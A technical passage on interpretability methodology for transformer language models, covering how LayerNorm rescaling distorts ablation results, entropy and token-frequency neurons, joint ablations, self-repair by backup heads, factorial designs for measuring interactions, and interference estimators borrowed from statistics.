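Ablating the head raises the probability of outputs whose logits are above the probability-weighted average and lowers the probability of the others. In the example this average is 2.58, which is below John's logit and above Mary's. On a prompt where "Mary" had the highest logit, ablating the same head would favour "Mary". A component that only enlarges the divisor will therefore appear to suppress whichever answer has the highest logit.

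Pure rescaling is easy to recognise if all the logits are available, because it multiplies every contrast by the same σ/σ′. A plot of ablated against intact contrasts is then a straight line through zero. Tokens off the line, such as "them" in the example, have changed in some other way. The line is exact for RMSNorm. For LayerNorm, the fixed bias that β adds to each logit must be subtracted first, because dividing by σ does not affect it.

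### Neurons that work through the divisor

Some neurons seem to do little apart from this rescaling. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* named them entropy neurons, after the measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. Their output weights are unusually large, yet they change every logit by nearly the same small amount. This is puzzling because weight decay should shrink large weights that do nothing useful.

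Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-2 small's output matrix turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. They decomposed the matrix into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly each affects the logits. The effect drops almost to zero at around the 755th direction. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the last dozen or so directions. Their output lengthens the residual stream and so increases the divisor, which brings all the logits closer together and makes the model less confident.

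If the vocabulary contained only the two names, the head in the example would work in the same way. Ablating it would raise the probability of "John" from 0.88 to 0.94, even though the head contributes directly to neither logit.

To test the explanation, Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a mean ablation. Let h be the final residual stream, n the neuron's activation, n̄ its average and w its output weights. The ablated stream is h′ = h + (n̄ − n) w, with mean μ′ and divisor σ′. Writing loss(·) for the loss the model incurs with a given normalised vector, and leaving out γ and β,

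total effect = average of | loss((h′ − μ′)/σ′) − loss((h − μ)/σ) |

direct effect = average of | loss((h′ − μ′)/σ) − loss((h − μ)/σ) |

The formulas differ only in what they divide the ablated stream by. The direct effect uses the divisor from the intact run, so it excludes any effect that comes through the change in scale.

They calculated the total and direct effects of six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small, using 25,600 tokens of web text. The two effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but they differed substantially for the entropy neurons. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total, so a method that counts only direct effects on the logits would miss most of what those neurons do.

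One minus the ratio of direct to total effect, which estimates the proportion due to the change in scale, was around 80% for entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Both effects are averages of absolute values, so this number is not strictly a share. If the direct path raised the loss by 0.3 and the change in scale lowered it by 0.2, the total effect would be 0.1 and the "share" would be −200%. Still, it is hard to see how such cancellation could produce the contrast with the random neurons.

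The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small is especially active on repeated text, where the model can copy what came before and becomes very confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once, and held the neuron's activation down to its earlier average during the repetition. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, compared with up to 20% on naturally occurring repetitions. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong, so an ablation scored only on prompts that the model answers correctly would make the neuron look mildly harmful.

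*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) looked for entropy neurons in models of up to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3-8B, neurons that write into the low-impact directions have smaller weights than other neurons, so large weights don't reliably identify them. The paper also tested prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". On some of these prompts, Phi-1.5 originally gave neither the learned answer nor the one in the prompt. Mean-ablating 12 entropy neurons made it copy the prompt's answer in 2.5% of those cases, compared with 0.3% for random sets of 12 neurons. In Llama-3-8B, the figure for entropy neurons was 6.2%.

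Rescaling alone cannot explain these switches, at least in Llama. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, and these models always output the top-ranked token. Ablating the neurons must therefore also change some tokens' logits relative to others. A small change would be enough where two answers were nearly tied.

Entropy neurons do not explain every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. That training changes the models' confidence, but the paper found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, before and after it. The comparison covers only the weights, so the neurons could still be more active in one model than in the other.

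### Neurons that follow token frequency

Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which change confidence without using the divisor. Such a neuron shifts each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs in the training text. If f_k is the frequency of token k, the pattern of shifts is

v_k = log f_k − average of log f over the vocabulary

To find these neurons in Pythia 410M, they ablated each neuron in the last layer and then restored the logits' component along v to its value before the ablation. If this removed most of the change in loss, the change had come mostly from the frequency pattern. For the five neurons they examined most closely, this correction reduced the change considerably.

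Stolfo and colleagues studied a neuron that lowers the model's confidence, suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. The neuron nonetheless brings the predictions closer to the plain token frequencies, which predictions tend to resemble when a model is uncertain. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

A logit contrast cancels this effect only if the two tokens are equally common. If a neuron adds b·v_k to each logit and "John" is twice as frequent as "Mary", ablating the neuron changes the contrast by −b log 2, or about −0.69b. The neuron would seem to be specific to these names, although its effect depends only on how common they are. Comparing answers of similar frequency avoids this problem, but it doesn't remove the effect of entropy neurons, which scale the contrast between any two tokens.

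### Keeping the divisor fixed

The simplest remedy is to record the divisor in the intact run and reuse it in the ablated one. The components' contributions then add up exactly, and ablating one does not change the others. In the two-dimensional example, the head no longer affects the names' logits.

Freezing the scale answers a narrower question than ordinary ablation because it measures only a component's direct effect. It leaves out the effect through the change in scale, which the intact model uses, so an entropy neuron would appear almost useless. Freezing also creates a state that the network never reaches by itself. A normalised vector always has the same size, but dividing by the frozen scale can give a vector of a different size. In the example, its root mean square is 0.71 instead of 1.

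Freezing the divisor can, however, serve as a control that rules out rescaling as the explanation for a result. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which looks for heads that take over when others fail, repeated its ablations with every LayerNorm divisor in GPT-2 small held at its intact value. If rescaling had produced the apparent backups, they should have vanished, but the score for identifying known backup heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect, so the rescaling had been adding noise.

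The rescaling that follows an ablation can either worsen or soften the damage. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies a few coordinates of the residual stream whose extremely large values largely determine the divisor. Zeroing them at the inputs of the full-attention layers cut a 340-million-parameter model's average score on four tasks from 28.9% to 4.5%. With the divisor frozen at those inputs, the score was 15.2%, so part of the damage came from enlarging everything that remained. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, freezing the divisor made the damage worse: the score after zeroing was 28.9% without freezing and 22.3% with it.

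Ablating one head can also rescale the other heads in its own layer. This happens in OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 because they normalise each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the heads' contributions in OLMo-3 added up to 3.05 times the correct total when the calculation left out the division performed by this normalisation, and 0.9999 times when it was included.

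Researchers often freeze the divisor even when they run no ablation. Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output by a token's row of the output matrix and divides by the intact σ, which gives the D_k in Rushing and Nanda's formula. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating transformer, holds LayerNorm's divisors constant so that the rest of the layer is linear. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* proposes doing the same when computing gradients, because ordinary gradients include the compensating rescaling and so underestimate a component's importance.

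### Taking LayerNorm out

Baroni and colleagues removed the problem by replacing the divisor in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a constant, the average σ at the moment of replacement, and training the model further so that it could adapt. Replacing all the divisors at once damaged the model irreparably, so they started with the LayerNorms before the MLPs, then moved to those before attention, and then to the final one, with some training after each step. An additional penalty kept the size of the residual stream similar across tokens.

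Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small took 300 training steps. The model's loss on held-out web text was then 3.080, compared with 3.013 for a control model that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorm. Longer training did not close the gap. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the loss was 0.025 higher than the control's.

They then checked direct logit attribution against a measured effect. For each attention head in GPT-2 small, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed the divisor, and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. They call this change the direct effect because it excludes any effect through later heads and MLPs. It includes the change in scale, unlike the direct effect in Stolfo and colleagues' experiment.

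| GPT-2 small | Average error of direct logit attribution, relative to the average measured effect |
|---|---|
| Original | 49% |
| Further training, LayerNorm kept | 58% |
| Further training, LayerNorm removed | 0% |

The zero follows from the algebra, since the two calculations are identical when the divisor doesn't change. The 49% means that in the original model, a standard way of calculating a head's contribution differs from the effect of subtracting that head by about half the effect's average size, before any later component has responded. The 95% interval is wide, from 30% to 66%.

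Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate activation patching with far fewer runs. On 480 indirect-object prompts, its errors were about as large in the model without LayerNorm as in the control, although researchers had suspected LayerNorm of causing many of the method's errors. Other nonlinear steps, such as those inside attention and the MLPs, must cause most of the errors, at least on this task.

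Removing LayerNorm also disabled the entropy neurons. In the original GPT-2 medium, mean-ablating the three strongest lowered the entropy of the predictions by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, the same ablation changed neither entropy nor loss. The neurons still had large weights pointing in the low-impact directions, but these could no longer affect the logits. This strongly supports Stolfo and colleagues' explanation, because the experiment removes the proposed mechanism and leaves the neurons in place.

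### Do results on the altered model apply to the original?

An attribution in the model without LayerNorm is exact for that model but may not be for the original. Baroni and colleagues say that the two kinds of model have similar internals, but that researchers should be cautious about using the altered models as stand-ins for the originals.

They found that GPT-2 medium became overconfident without LayerNorm, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Silencing the entropy neurons explains only part of this kind of change. When they ablated the three strongest of these neurons in the GPT-2 small control, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but a difference of about 0.06 in loss remained. Removing LayerNorm also shortened the vector of a text's first token. In the original model this vector reaches a length of about 3,600, far longer than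 those of other tokens, but without LayerNorm it stays between 300 and 500. The share of heads that direct much of their attention to the first token fell from 55% to 45%.

These differences may not matter much for a claim that a head copies a name, and the researcher can check by ablating the head in both models. However, the researcher cannot use the altered model to test a claim about confidence, because it lacks the mechanism, or to measure how much of an effect in the original model passes through the divisor.

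The altered GPT-2 XL also failed badly on a few unusual texts. Its average loss on the Pile, a large text collection, was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. Three sequences out of 10,000 caused the high average, and all three contained characters or combinations of characters missing from the extra training data. A normalisation layer limits how large the logits can become, and without one the model could give a wrong answer almost unlimited confidence.

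Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) analyse this role of the final layer in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*. With a final normalisation, doubling the residual stream leaves the logits unchanged, so training cannot reduce the loss by lengthening the stream. Without one, lengthening the stream enlarges all the logits, which lowers the loss on every token the model already ranks first. They prove that each small training step on such a token increases the length. To counteract this, they added a penalty that holds the length near a fixed target, and they phased out all the LayerNorms gradually and together. Their LayerNorm-free GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.65 on the Pile, so removing the LayerNorms does not inevitably cause the failure.

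They recommend keeping the final normalisation and removing the others, which was the most stable option. Direct logit attribution would still be inexact, because the remaining layer is the one that couples the logits most directly. But this would confine all the rescaling to one divisor per token, which is easy to record.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalisation layers from a GPT-2-sized model with a modified form of attention, and the loss rose by only 0.009. None of these models is larger than GPT-2 XL, and Kanavalau and colleagues trained models from scratch only up to 30 million parameters. They leave open whether the method would work for pre-training models with billions of parameters, or with the extreme activations of modern models. In a larger model, a researcher can still run each ablation with the divisor recomputed and again with it frozen, and report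 both results.

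## What do joint ablations show that single ablations miss?

A single ablation measures what a component does while the rest of the network is intact. If either of two components can do a job alone, ablating one has little effect, and a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. A joint ablation disables both in the same run. Their interaction is the change in output from the joint ablation minus the sum of the changes from the two single ablations.

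### An interaction can come from the readout

Suppose the log-odds of an answer would be 0 without two particular components, and each of them adds 2.

| Run | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 0.982 |
| Either component ablated | 2 | 0.881 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0.500 |

Each single ablation changes the log-odds by −2 and the joint ablation changes them by −4, so the interaction is zero. In probability, each single change is −0.101 and the joint change is −0.482, so the interaction is −0.280. The second ablation lowers the probability more than the first because a probability close to 1 changes little for a given change in log-odds.

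The −0.280 describes the network's behaviour, and it matters if you want to know how often the answer will survive both ablations. But it isn't evidence that either component reacts to the other, because here their contributions simply add.

Switching to log-odds does not always remove an interaction of this kind. Suppose three outputs, A, B and C, would all have logits of 0 without two components, one of which subtracts 5 from B's logit and the other 5 from C's. Ablating either component lowers A's log-odds by 4.31, because one rival with a logit of 0 is enough to bring them down to about 0. Ablating both lowers them by only 5.00, so the interaction is +3.63. The logit contrasts between A and each rival show no interaction. A logit contrast is therefore the safer readout for finding interactions inside a network, ideally with a second set of runs in which the final normalisation's divisor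 is frozen.

### Four runs for one component

Even a single component can interact with everything around it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this with two prompts, an original a and an altered a′. Each run takes the component's activation M from one prompt and the rest of the network's input from one prompt, which gives four combinations:

| | Rest of the network on the original prompt | Rest of the network on the altered prompt |
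|---|---|---|
| Component's activation from the original | Y(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| Component's activation from the altered prompt | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′) |

Y is the readout, here the logit contrast between the right and the wrong name. Noising compares the two runs in the left column, and denoising compares the two in the right column:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

INT = NIE − PIE

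NIE stands for natural indirect effect and PIE for pure indirect effect, two terms from mediation analysis. Both are positive if the component helps the right answer, so NIE is the negative of the change that noising causes. INT is the interaction between the component and the rest of the network. Noising, the usual form of activation patching, measures the sum of PIE and INT.

INT is zero if everything after the component is affine (a constant plus a weighted sum). Let h and h′ be the component's outputs on the two prompts, and let r be everything else in the residual stream at that point. An affine readout has the form Y = c + w·(r + h). Replacing h with h′ lowers Y by w·(h − h′) whatever r is, so the effect is the same in both columns. In a real transformer, the later layers are curved. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that |INT| is at most the product of three quantities: how much the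 component's output changes between the prompts, how much the rest of the stream changes, and the largest curvature of the later layers over the region between the four runs.

This bound helps explain why noising and denoising agreed closely on subject–verb agreement, where only one word changes (rank correlation 0.996), but little on indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium (0.15). In GPT-2 small, the correlation on indirect object identification was 0.919 when the altered prompts swapped the two names, and 0.509 when they replaced all the names so that none repeated. Most of the disagreement therefore depends on which altered prompt the researcher picks.

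We can see what the two scores miss by looking at individual heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small with a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Name mover heads copy a name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads steer them away from the name that occurs twice. The table gives results for four of the heads, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts, and their ranks among all 144 heads. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

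| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | +1.236 |

Restoring L9H9's output in the altered run adds 2.575 to the contrast. Corrupting the same output in the original run lowers the contrast by only 0.294, so a researcher who used only noising would rate the strongest name mover as a minor head. L5H5 and L8H6 show the reverse pattern. Their outputs are useful only if other heads also carry information from the original prompt, so denoising them alone adds almost nothing to the contrast.

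The two scores measure different things, so neither is the correct one, and reporting both takes only a few extra runs. Artificial test networks can hide the problem. Tracr, which compiles ordinary programs into transformers, stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction for any component. Good results on these benchmarks therefore don't show that a patching method can handle the interactions in a trained model.

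### Ablating whole groups

Researchers rarely stop at one component. They rank heads by their single effects, select a set, and then ablate the set or everything outside it. The single effects do not determine the result. For a set C of components, let Y(C) be the readout with all of C ablated. The joint change is

Y(C) − Y(∅) = sum of the single changes + sum of I(T) over every subset T of C with two or more members

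where I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R), summed over every subset R of T, including the empty one. For a pair, this is

I(A, B) = Y(A, B) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(∅)

which is the interaction defined above. Three components have three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the decomposition for patching, but it is pure arithmetic and holds for any replacement value. Mean ablation therefore has interactions between components too, although it defines no PIE or INT, because no single prompt produces the average activation.

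The largest interaction they report is between the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit and the other 118.

| Heads ablated | Change in the logit contrast |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | −4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | −1.44 |
| All 144 | −3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, on average and on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The changes from ablating each group separately add up to −6.19, so the interaction is about +2.5. The other heads shift the output towards the right name by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong name by about 1.1 when it is ablated. Single ablations of the intact network could not have revealed this change of sign.

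Interactions between individual heads are smaller. Ablating L8H6 alone lowers the contrast by 1.21, and ablating L5H5 alone lowers it by 1.08. Ablating both lowers it by 1.79, less than the sum of 2.29, because L8H6 uses information that L5H5 helps to supply. In all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a head that helps to detect the repeated name, ablating both heads lowered the contrast by less than the sum of their separate effects.

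### Compensation

When two components can replace each other, ablating both does more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. Wang and colleagues found such heads by ablating the three name movers together. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, then made up for much of the lost contribution to predicting the name.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they calculated how much each layer's output contributes directly to the top token's logit, with the normalisation divisor held fixed. They also replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, this ablation did less damage than the loss of the direct contribution alone would have done, even though it could also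 disrupt later layers.

In one example from "The Hydra Effect," ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. This response is called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which lower the top token's logit in the intact model, also helped it recover by lowering it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together reversed about 70% of the drop in the logit.

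Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network so that it doesn't come to depend on any one of them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor networks that still work without it, but they present this as conjecture.

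*Conditional Co-Ablation* later measured the effect of the backups in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit contrast only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight documented backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To check that the backups caused the recovery, the paper removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the contrast fell by a further 0.57.

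The eight heads are backups in different senses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared each head's effect before and after ablating the name movers. Ablating L10H2 lowered the contrast by 0.05 before and by 0.31 after. L11H2 changed from harming the right answer (by 0.36) to helping it (by 0.24). But L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, three of the four that most resemble name movers, had nearly the same effect before and after. Some of the disagreement with the original study may come from the replacement values, since Wang and colleagues used averages and the later experiment used activations from an altered prompt.

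### Backups and counterweights

Rushing and Nanda describe a possible explanation for this "self-repair" that is simpler than the name suggests, because the network doesn't have to detect damage and respond to it. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one always subtracts 0.7 of whatever the early one adds. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the network appears to have repaired the other 0.7. The next table compares this counterweight with a true backup, which does nothing until the early component is missing and then adds 0.7.

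| Run | Logit with a counterweight | Logit with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.3 | 1 |
| Early component ablated | 0 | 0.7 |
| Later component ablated | 1 | 1 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Ablating the early component changes the logit by −0.3 in both networks, and the interaction is −0.7 in both. Ablating only the later component distinguishes the networks, because this raises the logit by 0.7 if the component is a counterweight and has no effect if it is a backup. A joint ablation is therefore hard to interpret without both single ablations.

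*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that counterweights explain compensation in general. Its main experiment asks four language models whether statements are true or false, using pairs of statements that differ only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons carry a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the experiment turns their signal down gradually. A dose λ of +1 leaves a neuron at its normal value, −1 gives it its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. At each dose, the experiment measures how much a later component r contributes to the verdict, and fits a straight line:

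E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The contribution of a backup that switches on after damage should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise, whereas a counterweight's contribution should change in proportion to the dose. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these had a negative slope, meaning that their contribution rose as the signal fell. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

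The gradual response is good evidence against a switch for these components. The wider claim is less secure because the experiment covers only one task and components chosen for output weights that favour or suppress words about truth and falsity. A negative slope also does not show that a component opposes the answer in the intact network, because own_r may be large enough to keep its total contribution positive. This may be true of the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which contributed 0.57 towards the right name before any ablation. As a group, they were therefore neither dormant nor, on that measure, working against the right name.

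Truly dormant backups would be the hardest to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact network. No score calculated from those quantities can tell them apart, on any number of prompts. The paper proposes ablating a chosen set S first, then measuring how much each remaining component's effect grows. The change in a component's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interactions with members of S, from pairs up to the whole set.

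Ranking heads by this growth raised the score for identifying the known backups to 0.941, from 0.603 with single ablations. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the score to about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, the ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

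### When patching and ablation disagree without any interaction

Patching and ablation can give contradictory results that look like compensation even if the components' contributions simply add up. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) constructs a case in which a network answers "yes" if a score is positive, and two components contribute to that score.

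| | Each component contributes | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | +1 | 2 | Yes |
| Prompt B | −0.5 | −1 | No |
| Prompt B, one component patched from A | +1 and −0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Prompt B, one component zero-ablated | 0 and −0.5 | −0.5 | No |

Patching either component flips the answer, while ablating either one leaves it unchanged, even though the network does not compensate for the missing component. Patching moves the score by the difference between a component's contributions on the two prompts, which is 1.5. Zero ablation moves it by the size of the contribution on prompt B, which is 0.5. Khemais proves that neither quantity bounds the other. Someone who compared only the answers might wrongly conclude that each component controls the decision and that the network repairs itself when one is missing.

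Real components do not simply add, even within one layer, because ablating a head also changes the output of the MLP that follows it. Khemais measured this interaction in small transformers trained on an artificial task. Across 39 ablations, the additive model predicted the ablated network's behaviour less accurately when the interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83).

### What single patches cannot distinguish

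More single-component experiments may not settle whether two components interact, as Kadu and colleagues show geometrically. Suppose the output of a head A feeds a later head B, and the numbers a and b summarise their outputs. Suppose also that the two are related by the affine equation b = ma + c, and that the intact value of a is a₀.

If a researcher patches A, then B recomputes, and the pair (a, b) moves along the line b = ma + c. If the researcher patches B, then A keeps its intact value, and the pair moves along the line a = a₀. Single patches never leave these two lines. Now consider the term

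(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The first bracket is zero on one line and the second on the other, so adding any multiple of this term to a theory of how the output depends on a and b leaves every single-patch prediction unchanged. But the term is an interaction, so it changes the effect of B once A has changed.

A cubic polynomial in a and b has ten coefficients. The cubics that vanish on both lines are the term above multiplied by any linear polynomial, which has three coefficients, so single patches leave 3 of the 10 dimensions (30.0%) undetermined. With five components, a cubic has 56 coefficients. Single patches determine 16 of them and leave 40 (71.4%) undetermined. Patching several components at once, at four or more values each and in every combination, determines all the coefficients.

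These percentages apply only to affine connections. If the connection is a normalisation, undetectable terms start at degree five, and in the idealised softmax case every polynomial term is detectable. In 185 runs on three trained models, Kadu and colleagues found no cubic interaction that single patches missed completely. But single patches often gave only weak evidence, and in 171 of the runs the interaction predicted from the connection had a mean square more than ten times as large under joint patching as under single patching.

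They also propose a direct test of whether B's effect stays the same after A changes. Let Y(u, v) be the readout with A's output set to u and B's output set to v, and write 0 for a head's own intact output (not an output of zero). The four-point contrast is

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

If T is zero, replacing B's output has the same effect whether or not A has changed. Ordinary patching experiments omit two of the four runs. One is Y(u, v), where both heads' outputs are replaced. The other is Y(u, 0), where A's output is replaced and B's is held at its intact value. B has to be held fixed because it would normally recompute its output after A changes.

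Kadu and colleagues applied the test to S-Inhibition heads and the name movers they feed in GPT-2 small. In the median run, the name mover's effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size, measured as a root mean square over 256 combinations of replacement outputs. The largest single deviation in a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small change.

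The paper nevertheless calls the result exploratory. Its registered plan required a comparison with heads that have no known role in the task, and most of the contrasts for those heads were too close to numerical noise to resolve. The test is also narrow, because S-Inhibition heads are thought to work by changing which name a name mover copies, and setting the name mover's output removes that pathway. The small T shows only that the two heads combine almost additively in the model's output once their own outputs are set, not that they work independently.

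### A 2-by-2 design

Ordinary ablations can measure both parts of an interaction: how the output combines two components and how one component responds to the other. The measurement starts with a 2-by-2 factorial design, which tests two factors in all four combinations. Let A be the earlier component and B the later one.

1. Choose the prompt, the replacement value for each component, and the readout, preferably a logit contrast. The replacement values must stay the same throughout.
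2. Run the network intact (Y₀₀), with only A ablated (Y₁₀), with only B ablated (Y₀₁), and with both ablated (Y₁₁). Save all the logits, so that other readouts can be calculated later.
3. Calculate the interaction, Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀.
4. Run the network once more with A ablated and B held at its intact output. Call the result Y_held.
5. Repeat on other prompts, and report the spread as well as the average.

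The fifth run splits the interaction in two. Replacing Y₁₀ with Y_held in step 3 gives the four-point contrast T, so

interaction = T − (Y₁₀ − Y_held)

The bracket is the part of A's effect that passes through B's response. In the counterweight example, Y_held is −0.7, because the later component keeps subtracting 0.7 after the early one is ablated. In the backup example, Y_held is 0. In both, T is zero and the response is 0.7, which accounts for the whole interaction of −0.7. If B comes before A or is beside it in the same layer, B cannot respond to A's ablation, and the interaction equals T.

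Vaidyanathan and colleagues report results for the first four runs in GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the ending should be greater than 32. The readout is the average logit of the valid endings minus the average logit of the others. Mean-ablating the layer 1 MLP changed the readout by −0.374, mean-ablating the layer 2 MLP changed it by −0.517, and ablating both changed it by −1.107. The interaction is therefore −0.216. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowers the readout by 0.374 when the layer 2 MLP is intact and by 0.590 when it is also ablated. Without the fifth run, these figures do not show whether the layer 2 MLP responded to the loss of the layer 1 MLP or whether later layers combined the two MLPs' outputs nonlinearly.

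For a given prompt, readout and pair of replacement values, the four runs determine, without sampling error, the effect of each component with the other intact, its effect with the other ablated, and the interaction. But the interaction is symmetric in A and B, so it cannot show which component backs up which. It also doesn't show what would happen if a third component were missing.

The cost rises quickly with the number of components. Testing every combination of n components takes 2ⁿ runs per prompt.

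| Combinations tested | Runs per prompt for 26 heads | Runs per prompt for 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Intact and single ablations | 27 | 145 |
| Also every pair | 352 | 10,441 |
| Also every set of three | 2,952 | 497,785 |
| All combinations | 67,108,864 | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

It is feasible to ablate every pair of heads in GPT-2 small, but testing pairs may not be enough. If any one of three heads can produce the answer alone, ablating one or two of them leaves the answer intact, and only ablating all three together removes it.

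One way to reduce the number of runs is to measure how much each component's effect grows after one chosen set is removed. This takes two runs per candidate and two shared reference runs, or 284 runs when the chosen set is the three name movers and the candidates are the other 141 heads. It gives only the total of each candidate's interactions, of every order, with the chosen set. Another way is to treat whole groups as the factors, so two groups need only four runs regardless of their size. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) does this with induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed its earlier occurrence. It mean-ablates a model's five strongest induction heads, then the rest of the group of connected heads that contains most induction heads, then the whole group.

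Non-additivity can come from a curved readout, a counterweight or a chain of dependent heads as well as from redundancy, so that paper's description of it as "the signature of redundancy" is too strong as a general rule. Both shortcuts also depend on starting with the right set. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because they already had a theory of what the name movers did and ablated all three at once.

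## Can estimators built for interference be used on network outputs?

Testing every combination of 26 attention heads takes 67 million runs per prompt, because each head can be intact or ablated. Statisticians who study interference have the same problem. In a village of 26 people, one person's risk of infection could depend on which of the others are vaccinated, and no trial could observe every pattern. Statisticians usually choose a rule that assigns each pattern a probability, and then estimate the average outcome under that rule.

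These averages are useful for ablation experiments. Most of the estimators are less useful, because statisticians designed them to compensate for outcomes nobody can observe, and a researcher can run a network under any pattern of ablations. None of the statistical papers below covers ablation or the softmax, so the applications to networks are this report's own, based on the papers' definitions.

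### Two-stage experiments

*Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that a vaccine trial can randomise in two stages. In the first stage, groups such as villages are randomly assigned a policy, for example to vaccinate half of their members or none. In the second, members of each group are randomly chosen to get the vaccine according to that policy. Hudgens and Halloran used this design in 2008 to define four effects under partial interference.

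Liu, Hudgens and colleagues (2018), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Observational Studies with Partial Interference*, write the effects for policies that treat each person independently with probability α, a version they take from Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele (2012). Let μ(a, α) be a unit's average outcome when its own treatment is a (1 for treated, 0 for untreated) and every other unit in its group receives the treatment with probability α. Let μ(α) be the average when the unit's own treatment also follows the policy. Then

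own-treatment effect = μ(1, α) − μ(0, α)

spillover effect = μ(0, α₁) − μ(0, α₀)

total effect = μ(1, α₁) − μ(0, α₀)

overall effect = μ(α₁) − μ(α₀)

Liu and colleagues call the own-treatment effect the direct effect, a term with a different meaning in mediation analysis. The total effect is the own-treatment effect at α₁ plus the spillover effect. This sum differs from the total effect of a single ablation, which includes every route from one component to an output while all other components stay intact.

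For a network, each prompt can serve as a group. Suppose three classes A, B and C have logits of 2, 1 and 0 before any ablation. Each class has its own component, which only adds 2 to that class's logit. Treating a class means ablating its component. The probability of A then depends on all three treatments.

| Other components ablated | Rival log-sum of A | p_A with A's component intact | p_A with A's component ablated | Change |
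|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.313 | 0.665 | 0.212 | −0.453 |
| B's | 0.313 | 0.844 | 0.422 | −0.421 |
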